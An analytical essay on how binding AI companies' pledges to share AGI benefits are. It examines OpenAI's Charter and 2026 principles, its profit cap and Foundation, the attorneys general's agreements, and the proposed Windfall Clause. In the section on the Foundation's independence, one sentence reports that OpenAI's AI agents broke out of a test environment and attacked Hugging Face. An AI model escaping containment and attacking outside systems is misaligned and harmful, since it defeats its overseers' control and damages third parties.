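# AI companies' pledges to share the benefits of AGI, and how binding they are

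## What the pledges promise: OpenAI's Charter and its later principles

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do, and companies define it differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If machines do most paid work better than people, much of what employers now pay in wages could go to whoever owns the machines.

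Some of the people building AI have said they want its benefits to be widely shared. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said it would be "a failure" if most of the value went to "a handful of companies in the West Coast of the United States". It also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wants the benefits to reach "all of humanity, ideally". OpenAI turned the same wish into a written public commitment, the simplest form of pledge. People inside and outside the company have since tried or proposed stronger versions, including charitable ownership, a contract to give away extreme profits, and shares or computing power for citizens.

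### Who might capture the gain, and what sharing it could mean

Training the most capable systems takes computing power that few organisations can afford, and a company that has trained one can run as many copies as it has chips for. A company with a clear lead could in effect sell labour to the whole economy. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AGI, also lists governments and the AI systems themselves as possible winners. None of this is certain, because if several companies sell systems of similar quality, competition will push prices down towards cost and customers will keep most of the gain.

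Legislators have not pressed the point much. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that witnesses largely treated AI as benefiting everyone, without asking whether a small group might get most of the benefits.

Part of the trouble is that "sharing the benefits" can mean at least four things:

- People get access to the product, free or at a price they can afford.
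- People get money, through taxes, donations or direct payments.
- People own something, such as shares in an AI company, and the returns belong to them by right.
- People get a say in what the companies build and how they release it.

Seger and colleagues draw up a similar list: use, development, profits and governance. Ownership should be listed separately because a payer can change its mind and stop paying, while a shareholder keeps the share. Seger and colleagues mainly warn against treating access as all that matters. People can benefit without access, since a few licensed researchers could run a dangerous drug-discovery system and everyone could still have the medicines. Giving the public a say might also reduce access, because they could vote to restrict a system. *The Right to AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes a privilege to use a technology from a power to reshape it.

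Five questions are enough to judge any promise of this kind: who owes what, to whom it is owed, what triggers the obligation, who can enforce it, and who can change it. A mortgage contract, for example, specifies all five. The last two questions determine whether a promise is binding, which means that someone other than its maker can enforce it and its maker cannot cancel it alone.

### The Charter, clause by clause

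The Charter's first section, "Broadly distributed benefits", commits OpenAI "to use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" so that AGI benefits all. This obliges OpenAI only to use whatever influence it obtains, which could be none. The company also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. In that case another firm would hold the profits, and that firm may have promised nothing. The word "all" is also ambiguous, since it could mean every person or people on the whole. A change that made the world richer on average but a tenth of its people poorer would satisfy only the second reading.

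The pledge takes effect when AGI is deployed, but the Charter has never included a numerical threshold for AGI or an independent panel to verify that it has arrived. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a major investor, came to include both. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the contract's treatment of AGI changed. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived, so both companies needed to know when that was. Their 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they added an independent panel of experts to verify any announcement of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technological progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the clause.

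The same sentence also commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This commitment does not depend on AGI being built, so it has applied since 2018, and it comes closest to a plain prohibition. But someone has to decide when power is "unduly" concentrated, and OpenAI appointed no one to do so. The word "uses" most naturally covers what customers and governments do with the technology, and it is debatable whether it also covers OpenAI's own growth.

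The Charter then uses its strongest language: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary manages someone else's affairs and must put that person's interests first, as a trustee does for a child who will inherit. Normally the beneficiary of such a duty can complain to a court. Humanity cannot, and the Charter gives no one the right to complain on its behalf. Whether the Charter has any legal force depends on charity law. The word "primary" also leaves room for other duties. In the third sentence, OpenAI says it expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to "minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders, but not to eliminate them.

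The passage therefore specifies no amount, no date, no recipient narrower than humanity and no enforcer. The lack of detail is partly defensible, because nobody in 2018 knew what AGI would earn or who would build it, and any figure would have been a guess. But that uncertainty does not justify leaving out an enforcer, since a company can appoint one without knowing either of those things.

The Charter also has no amendment procedure, so OpenAI can rewrite it at any time. But it is still on the company's website, and Willison found its wording unchanged since at least March 2019. By contrast, Fortune (2026) counted six changes to OpenAI's mission statement across nine annual tax filings, the last of which removed every reference to safety. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

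### The texts of 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a second set of principles without withdrawing the first. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), written by the company's chief executive, lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity and its undertaking about conflicts of interest. Euronews (2026) noted that it also omits the 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Of the Charter's promises, this was the most likely to require a sacrifice from the company. The Charter gave a typical trigger for it, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

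The Charter and the five new principles are both online, but in its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) says the principles guide its work and does not mention the Charter.

Altman's text also uses softer verbs than the Charter. The Charter's passage on benefits opens with "We commit", while the corresponding line in Altman's text is "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life". The word "committed" appears only at the end of his text, about doing "our part to make the future better than the past". On power, the Charter made a promise about what OpenAI itself would enable. Altman's text says OpenAI will "resist the potential of this technology to consolidate power", which presents the technology as the source of the danger.

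Altman writes that democratic processes, not AI labs alone, should settle key decisions about AI. This goes further than the Charter, which contains nothing similar, but he does not specify which decisions or what process. The principle on adaptability contains a promise to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but it does not give the public a vote on those changes.

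The larger shift is that distributing the money becomes mostly the state's task, while OpenAI still supplies the product. Altman writes that the world needs far more AI infrastructure for prosperity to be widely shared, and that governments "may need to consider new economic models". The June policy agenda is more specific. It says OpenAI will work with policymakers on benefits that follow workers from job to job, on tax changes and safety nets, and on public wealth funds that would invest on citizens' behalf. There is a decent argument for this division, since a company cannot tax its rivals and voters might well object if a few executives decided who should get what. But it also means that OpenAI can hardly break the promise about money, because governments would have to keep it.

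Five days after the agenda, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). It has three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They also write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", which doesn't guarantee a share or specify who would provide the opportunity. The personal AGI is a more definite goal because it is a specific product for everyone, but it has no date, price or minimum quality. The same day, OpenAI said it had filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The timing proves nothing about motive, but a listing would add public shareholders to the stakeholders whose interests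 might conflict with humanity's.

Critics have mostly focused on the gap between OpenAI's words and its position. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise, contrasts the pledge against concentrated power with OpenAI's place as one of the most powerful companies in its industry. Altman's answer is that buying huge amounts of computing power, which may "look weird", is how AI becomes cheap enough for everybody. On 30 November, OpenAI added in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition between companies helps to prevent a concentration of power. That may be true, but a competitive market would have this effect whether or not OpenAI had promised anything.

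Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, is kinder about the principles themselves, since they give regulators and users a standard for judging later decisions. But Harvey questions whether OpenAI, which wrote the standard, is best placed to enforce it. Harvey also cites an earlier pledge that did specify an amount. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term AI safety, but the team reportedly received far less, and OpenAI dissolved it before it had finished its work. Specifying an amount is evidently not enough if nobody outside the company can enforce the pledge.

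### Whether access counts as distribution

OpenAI's best reply is that the sharing has already begun. About 1.2 billion people use its products each week, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the company's September developer event. Most of them pay nothing. Earlier in the year, when OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, it had just over 50 million subscribers, or about one user in eighteen.

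Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays for it. If someone uses ChatGPT for free to successfully contest a $300 medical bill, they are $300 better off without the need for a fund, tax or committee. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Electric light and water pumps changed families' lives without their needing to own shares in the power company. People can also start benefiting from access now, whereas a promise to share AGI profits gives them no money until those profits exist.

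OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep this promise, which arguably makes it more dependable than a charitable one. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes abundance as both part of the mission and the "economic engine" of the business, because cheaper AI makes more work worth doing and more use brings in more revenue. TechSpot reported that OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models by 80% on 30 July. Advertising helps pay for the free version, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's policy agenda adds that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, but this is weak evidence, because most of the world's workers earn less than that and the same would be true of almost any mass product.

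One objection to all this is that customers own nothing, and the seller can raise the price, reduce the service or close the account. OpenAI already varies access by what people pay. The 80% price cut did not apply to its flagship model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) records that at the September event OpenAI launched always-on AI agents only for its higher paid tiers, along with a new $500 plan. These agents are about the closest thing on sale to a "personal AGI", and free users do not get them. OpenAI may also reduce access for good reasons. In his principles, Altman foresees periods when the company will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

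OpenAI can point out that customers who dislike its terms can currently go to a rival, but the pledges matter most if one company pulls so far ahead that it has no comparable rival. The history of electricity also casts some doubt on relying on the market. Private utilities left most American farms without power until the mid-1930s, when the federal government began lending for rural lines, largely to cooperatives owned by their customers.

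Suppose a bookkeeper who earns $45,000 a year and uses the free version of ChatGPT is replaced by an AI service that costs her employer $3,000 a year (both figures are invented). She can still use ChatGPT to help her apply for benefits, retrain or set up on her own, but her former clients have the same free tool. She can sell her work only where she and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything" is not the future they want, but this is a hope about the labour market and gives her no claim on anyone. Unlike a free account, cash would pay her rent, and it could also buy her a subscription.

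Money from OpenAI would not fully compensate her either. Of her former $45,000 wage, the AI company receives $3,000, and only part of that is profit. The other $42,000 stays with her employer, or goes to its customers if competition forces its prices down. The less OpenAI charges for its product, the more of the gain goes to employers and their customers. No promise about OpenAI's own profits could cover that gain, though a tax could.

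## Ownership and charity law: OpenAI's profit cap, its Foundation and the attorneys general

A company can make a promise harder to break by building it into its ownership structure. If a charity holds a quarter of the shares, it is entitled to a quarter of every dividend. A company can also sell investors a claim that ends once they have made a certain amount. OpenAI has tried both. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and charity law requires a nonprofit to use its property for its stated purpose. Since 2019 it has combined that nonprofit with a business that can take investors' money.

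### The profit cap of 2019

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than donors were likely to give. It created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and offered investors and employees capped returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019).

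In TechCrunch's example, an investor with a $10 million stake collects a share of the profits until the payments total $1 billion. After that, the investor's share goes to the nonprofit. Each investor had a separate cap, so one could reach the limit while others were still collecting.

The cap of 100 times applied only to the first round. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 600 within ten years.

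Unlike the Charter, the cap specified who would pay, who would receive the money and what would trigger payment. Its weakness was that only the nonprofit's board could enforce it, and the same board controlled the business. Investors signed documents accepting that the Charter came before their returns, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". But OpenAI also wrote that it might update the structure "as the world changes", and it did so six years later.

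### What replaced the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, leaving it as a minority shareholder that would fund health care, education and science. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to step in, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, which made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The restructuring also removed the profit caps, and investors, employees and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, hold ordinary shares.

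In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. That was 26% of a company worth $500 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares later on set terms. It gets these shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of the plan's critics. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

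The Foundation pledged to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on technical work to make society more resilient to AI, but gave no dates. It has so far spent little relative to its wealth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which shows $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025. Grants that year came to about $41 million, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation had owned the shares for only two months and could not easily sell them. 凤凰网 reported on 4 December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. Because the Foundation is not a private foundation, it is not covered by the rule that generally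 requires American private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, which on $167 billion would exceed $8 billion.

Under the old structure, OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell it at all. Now the company can sell AGI like any other product. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped write the coalition's statement, considers this the public's biggest loss in the deal (80,000 Hours podcast, 2025).

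### Who gains from the exchange

Whether the restructuring was good for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Before it, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity, plus everything above the caps. Suppose that investors and employees could have collected a total of $2 trillion before reaching their caps, that the company's value equals the total it eventually pays its owners, and that it issues no new shares. The $2 trillion figure is invented, because OpenAI has never published the caps.

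| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

The Foundation would get the same amount under either arrangement if the company were worth about 1.35 times the total that the caps would have allowed, whatever that total was. Below that value, the Foundation is much better off with shares. Far above it, the Foundation loses most of what the cap would have brought in. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the warrant would have to give the Foundation another 54% of the company to make up the difference.

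A distribution commitment matters most in the bottom row, where one company has captured a large part of the economy. The cap worked like insurance against that outcome, and the nonprofit gave up most of that insurance for a larger stake in the ordinary case. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit had owned most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and ended up with about a quarter. Not For Private Gain, more cautiously, would accept the deal if the stake and warrant matched the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, but outsiders cannot check this because the caps and the warrant are both secret. The attorneys general had more information. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, and California agreed not to object partly on the basis that the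 terms were financially fair to the nonprofit.

OpenAI argues that an unlimited claim on a company is worth little to a charity if the company cannot raise money. The sums are large. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed, as part of the restructuring, to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. Investors who provide money on that scale usually want shares with no cap on their value. In May 2025 Altman told employees that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. Taylor adds that the Foundation now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives", whereas under the cap it might have waited decades for its first large payment. Because the Foundation owns shares, it also gains whenever the company grows.

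This is a good argument for giving the charity shares but a weaker one for abolishing the cap, since OpenAI could have set a much higher cap and still kept a claim on extreme profits. Altman's point about competition can also support keeping a high cap. If many companies share the market, none of them will earn enough to reach it, so investors give up little by accepting it.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

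A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to defend their own interests in court, so the state does it for them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so that job falls to Attorney General Kathy Jennings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a similar duty to protect charitable assets in his state. The Markup (2025) reported that Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI in December 2024 about the clause in its founding documents that makes its assets "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

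Members of the public generally cannot sue. If they could, anyone who disliked a charity's decisions might take it to court, and OpenAI, with eight billion beneficiaries, would face contradictory demands. A charity's own directors usually can sue, and courts sometimes hear cases brought by donors or people with a special interest.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued OpenAI and Altman for $150 billion over the company's move away from its original form. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict resolved Musk's claims but did not establish that the new structure serves the mission, and either attorney general could still bring a case on that point.

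Relying on attorneys general has a drawback, because they also answer to their own voters. California's agreement with OpenAI opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue that the company brings to the state, and its first term keeps the headquarters there. No one negotiating the agreement needed the votes of people in Kenya or Brazil, who belong to "all of humanity" just as much, though this does not show that Bonta bargained badly for people outside California.

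### What the attorneys general obtained

The fullest record of the terms is the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N, and as long as it keeps them:

- it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them;
- the company needs its written approval to change the company's mission, sell major assets or weaken the Class N rights.

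On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission.

The memorandum is legally binding and firmer than any other pledge OpenAI has made to the public. The attorney general can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

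But very little of the memorandum concerns distribution. It does not fix any amount or share of profits that must reach the public. It is, by its own terms, the parties' complete agreement, and it does not mention the $25 billion pledge. The rule that puts the mission first applies only to safety and security, so directors can weigh shareholders' returns against the public benefit when they set prices, lobby governments or decide which countries to serve first. The Foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares, and with them its control rights. The attorney general is entitled to notice of a change of control but cannot veto it, and would have to persuade a court to stop it.

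The two states also treated the Charter differently. Under Delaware's conditions, the company carries out its mission "using the principles" in the Charter. In California's memorandum, the company agrees to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use". The summary of Whitmer's podcast interview calls the Charter "binding". The Not For Private Gain coalition welcomes the renewed promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and assist it. But the coalition points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

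The cautious reading seems right. If OpenAI took the Charter down or openly disowned it, either attorney general would have grounds to complain, which was much less clear before 2025. But the notice requirement covers the mission in the company's certificate, and the memorandum does not expressly forbid OpenAI from rewording the Charter. The Charter's passage on benefits is also so loosely worded that a court would find little in it to enforce.

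The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation carries more weight than the Charter or the mission statements that OpenAI repeatedly reworded in its tax filings. The 2020 version, which the podcast's host read out, says the purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It adds that the corporation "may" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology and its associated benefits". The word "may" permits distribution without requiring it. The nonprofit could probably spend all its money on medical research in California and still be within its purpose.

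### Whether the Foundation acts as an independent owner

Legal powers have little effect if the people who hold them don't want to use them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. When the restructuring took effect, the computer scientist Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required at least one more such director within a year. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that OpenAI had not yet named one and had instead appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a significant OpenAI customer.

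Some evidence now contradicts Weissman's claim, at least on safety. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Musk's trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. But the coalition found no sign that the committee has its own staff, although the Foundation has hired people to make grants. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The public does not know what the committee had heard about earlier warning signs.

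There is no comparable evidence about distribution. No one has reported a case in which the Foundation made the company charge less, serve poorer users or forgo profit so that more people would benefit. The warrant may even work against the public interest. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant's 15-year deadline gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

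### What a stock market listing would change

Three months after OpenAI filed for a possible listing, Altman said it would not go public in 2026, citing AI safety and alignment (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026 amid AI safety concerns*). Not For Private Gain refers to reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner.

A company usually sells new shares when it goes public, which reduces existing shareholders' percentages. If the new shares made up a tenth of the enlarged company, a 26% stake would fall to 23.4%. *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports that OpenAI has discussed a 5% stake for the US government, which would also dilute existing shareholders if OpenAI issued new shares for it. Dilution need not make the Foundation poorer, since the company receives cash for the new shares. A listing would also give the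 Foundation a market in which to sell its shares, and it will probably need one to pay out $25 billion.

The Foundation would lose some control by selling shares, though. Holders of two-thirds of the shares can remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation holds 26%, removing a director against its wishes would take the votes of about 90% of the other shares. If it held 15%, about 78% would be enough. The Foundation could still appoint replacements through its Class N shares if those rights survive the listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that they will.

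Listing OpenAI's shares on a stock exchange could also let more people sue. Shareholders in a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue the directors for neglecting its public purpose, but in a private company they need 2% of the shares, which was about $10 billion worth when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. A group of concerned citizens could plausibly raise that much. Other shareholders, however, could still press the directors for higher profits.

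### A personal pledge for comparison

At Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, all of the co-founders have personally pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to chief executive Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The pledge sets no upper limit on the amount, so the gifts would grow with the company. For a hypothetical founder's stake of $10 billion, the pledge would come to $8 billion.

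The pledge by Anthropic's co-founders binds only them, and in Amodei's wording only as a matter of conscience. It does not bind Anthropic or its other shareholders, who own most of the company. A charity can sometimes sue over a gift promised to it, but this pledge names no charity and sets no date. The co-founders choose the causes and could change their minds.

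## A contract triggered by extreme profits: the Windfall Clause

A contract with a particular charity or trust gives the recipient the right to sue for the money, which the Anthropic co-founders' pledge does not. A company may also readily sign such a contract if it would have to pay only in a future it considers unlikely.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract in which an AI company would promise now to give away part of its profits if they ever became larger than any company has earned before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had the idea first, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *windfall clause*, and O'Keefe's group at Oxford developed it, partly with funding from OpenAI. The company would owe the money to a "distributor", a separate body that signs the contract and spends the money or passes it on. OpenAI's old profit cap was a related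 design, but it limited each investor's return, while the clause is based on the whole company's profit.

### The brackets

The payment depends on the company's pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The suggested schedule works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Portion of that slice owed |
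|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they put gross world product at $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

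In 2018 the most profitable technology company, Apple, earned about 0.06% of GWP and would have owed nothing. The largest technology companies have since crossed the first threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made roughly $160 billion before tax in 2025, when GWP was about $117 trillion. The first $117 billion would be exempt, and Alphabet would owe 1% of the other $43 billion, or about $430 million. It would need to earn about seven times as much to reach the 20% bracket. The clause deliberately includes small early payments to get the company and the distributor used to the arrangement. These payments would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

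The schedule collects much more from one giant company than from several large ones. If a single company earned 4.5% of today's GWP in profit, it would owe about $830 billion. If five companies earned 0.9% each, they would owe about $47 billion between them, although the total profit is the same. The clause therefore insures against one company taking almost all the profit, and the 2020 report acknowledges that other outcomes need other policies.

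### Why directors could lawfully sign

The directors of an American company have to act in its interests, so it is surprising that they could promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the report's legal analysis concerns Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. Delaware lets companies give to charity if the gifts are reasonable, and its courts look to a federal tax rule that limits deductions for such gifts to 10% of taxable income. Large payments under the clause would exceed that limit.

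O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would be absurd pay for running a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

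They also estimate the expected cost. Suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Using a 10% annual discount rate, they calculate a present cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual method divides by 1.1 and gives nearly $1.1 billion. Either way the cost is modest, especially since it covers all future years and the donor's figure covers only one.

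In return, the company might find it easier to hire idealistic researchers and might face less risk of punitive taxes or nationalisation. The report gives a precedent for the second motive. The Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo for the first atomic bombs made so much money that it feared a political backlash, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

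The argument that signing has a low expected cost gets weaker as AGI gets closer. If a company in late 2026 had a one in ten chance of owing the same $488 billion a year from 2036, the expected cost in present value would be about $200 billion. Few boards would sign at that cost, and a shareholder who challenged the decision would have a much better case. Signing early is safer because shareholders generally have about three years from the signing to sue.

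### Who would hand out the money

The report sketches three distributors:

- A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, whose expert managers would make grants to the projects that do the most good per dollar. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and the fund's charter could give an outside party the right to sue them.
- A Windfall Trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. It could pay out the money or invest it for later generations.
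- An AI for Good Fund, in which an oversight body would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

The choice matters a great deal because $488 billion shared among ten billion people would give each only about $49 a year. Shared among the poorest 700 million, it would give each about $700, which could transform the life of someone living on two dollars a day. But people in rich countries who had lost their jobs would then get nothing, although compensating them was one of the reasons for proposing the clause.

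### Whether a company could escape

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who later co-led a team at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that it would be extremely hard to write a clause that survives a company's search for loopholes, because the company could far outspend the drafters. A company with $11 trillion in annual profits might rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid paying for a single year. If the drafters had $10 million, the company could outspend them a million to one. Leike's most lopsided example was the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two activists who had about £30,000. The activists lost at a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

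Leike's figure assumes a clause that takes nearly all of the profit. In the 2060 economy, the suggested brackets would charge that company about $1.7 trillion, still 170,000 times the drafting budget. O'Keefe suggests choosing the recipient carefully. Billions of individual beneficiaries could hardly organise a lawsuit, but a single trust that expects hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong incentive to hire good lawyers, and the contract can make the company pay their fees. Extra spending on lawyers also brings diminishing returns. This deals fairly well with the cost of going to court. It does less about loopholes, because a rich recipient can argue over a badly written term but can't rewrite it. No contract can do much if the company is powerful enough to bribe or threaten judges, a possibility the 2020 report itself raises.

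John Bridge, then a law student, found another problem in English law. When someone breaks a contract, English courts usually award damages meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the contract had been kept. Suppose a company expects the clause to cost it $500 billion and breaks the contract before the profits arrive. The judge has to estimate how likely those profits were. If the judge says 2%, the damages are $10 billion (these figures are invented), and if the judge considers the profits "remote speculation", there are none. Either way, the company pays far less by breaking the contract than by performing it. Economists and lawyers call this efficient breach.

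The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, an order to do what the contract says. But English courts tend to refuse this where money would be an adequate remedy, where the promise was purely a gift, or where the order would make the company break a contract with an innocent third party. So a company might sell its most promising AI unit to an outside buyer for shares in the buyer, then pass those shares on to its own shareholders. The 2020 report argued that such a sale gains nothing, because the price counts as profit and triggers the clause. That argument holds only if the price reflects what the unit will earn, and in Bridge's scenario the company sells before outsiders realise how much that is.

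Bridge suggests having the company pay in shares of a special class. English courts regard some shares as unique, so they are more willing to order a company to hand them over. The distributor should also promise something in return, so that the contract isn't a pure gift. Bridge doubts that even this would stop a well-advised company from avoiding payment. Enforcement is easier once the profits exist, though, because a judge can no longer call them speculative.

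### Whether signing would make the race safer

Investors may prefer a company that has not signed. If two AI companies look equally promising and one must give away a fifth of its profits above some level, the other offers a better return. It may raise more money and win, in which case the clause would have helped the less generous company. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting the company issue new shares whose claim on the profits comes before the distributor's. A former equity analyst pointed out that these shares would dilute the pledge. If 80 existing shares fall under the clause and the company issues 10 exempt ones, the top rate drops from 50% to about 44%, and after enough funding rounds hardly any of the pledge would be left. If the new shares are not exempt, investors still bear the cost. O'Keefe has since favoured issuing low-ranking shares on the day of signing and holding them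 in trust, so that later investors know what they are buying into.

Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause could raise the prize for winning. Without the clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company gets 10% of the profits. If the clause takes half the profits, the executive gets only 5% personally but may also decide how to spend the other 50% on good causes. Many very rich people have strong political aims, and for them controlling a giant charitable fund is almost as good as owning the money. They might race harder to keep a rival from controlling it.

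Commenters replied that the 2020 report gives the money to an independent trust, which the executive would not control. Larks answered that no company had set up a binding trust of this kind, and that managers would have a large say in designing one. Larks proposes that companies name their beneficiaries in advance, and ideally that they all name the same ones, such as everyone on Earth in equal cash payments. The same people would then get the money whether an executive won or lost the race. This seems a good reason to settle the distributor's rules before companies sign, although the 2020 report allows them to be settled later.

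Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) are much more optimistic in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They add the clause to an earlier mathematical model of an AI race, in which safety precautions slow a company down. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. The model also includes "enmity", which is how bad a rival's win is for a company, on a scale where 1 is as bad as disaster.

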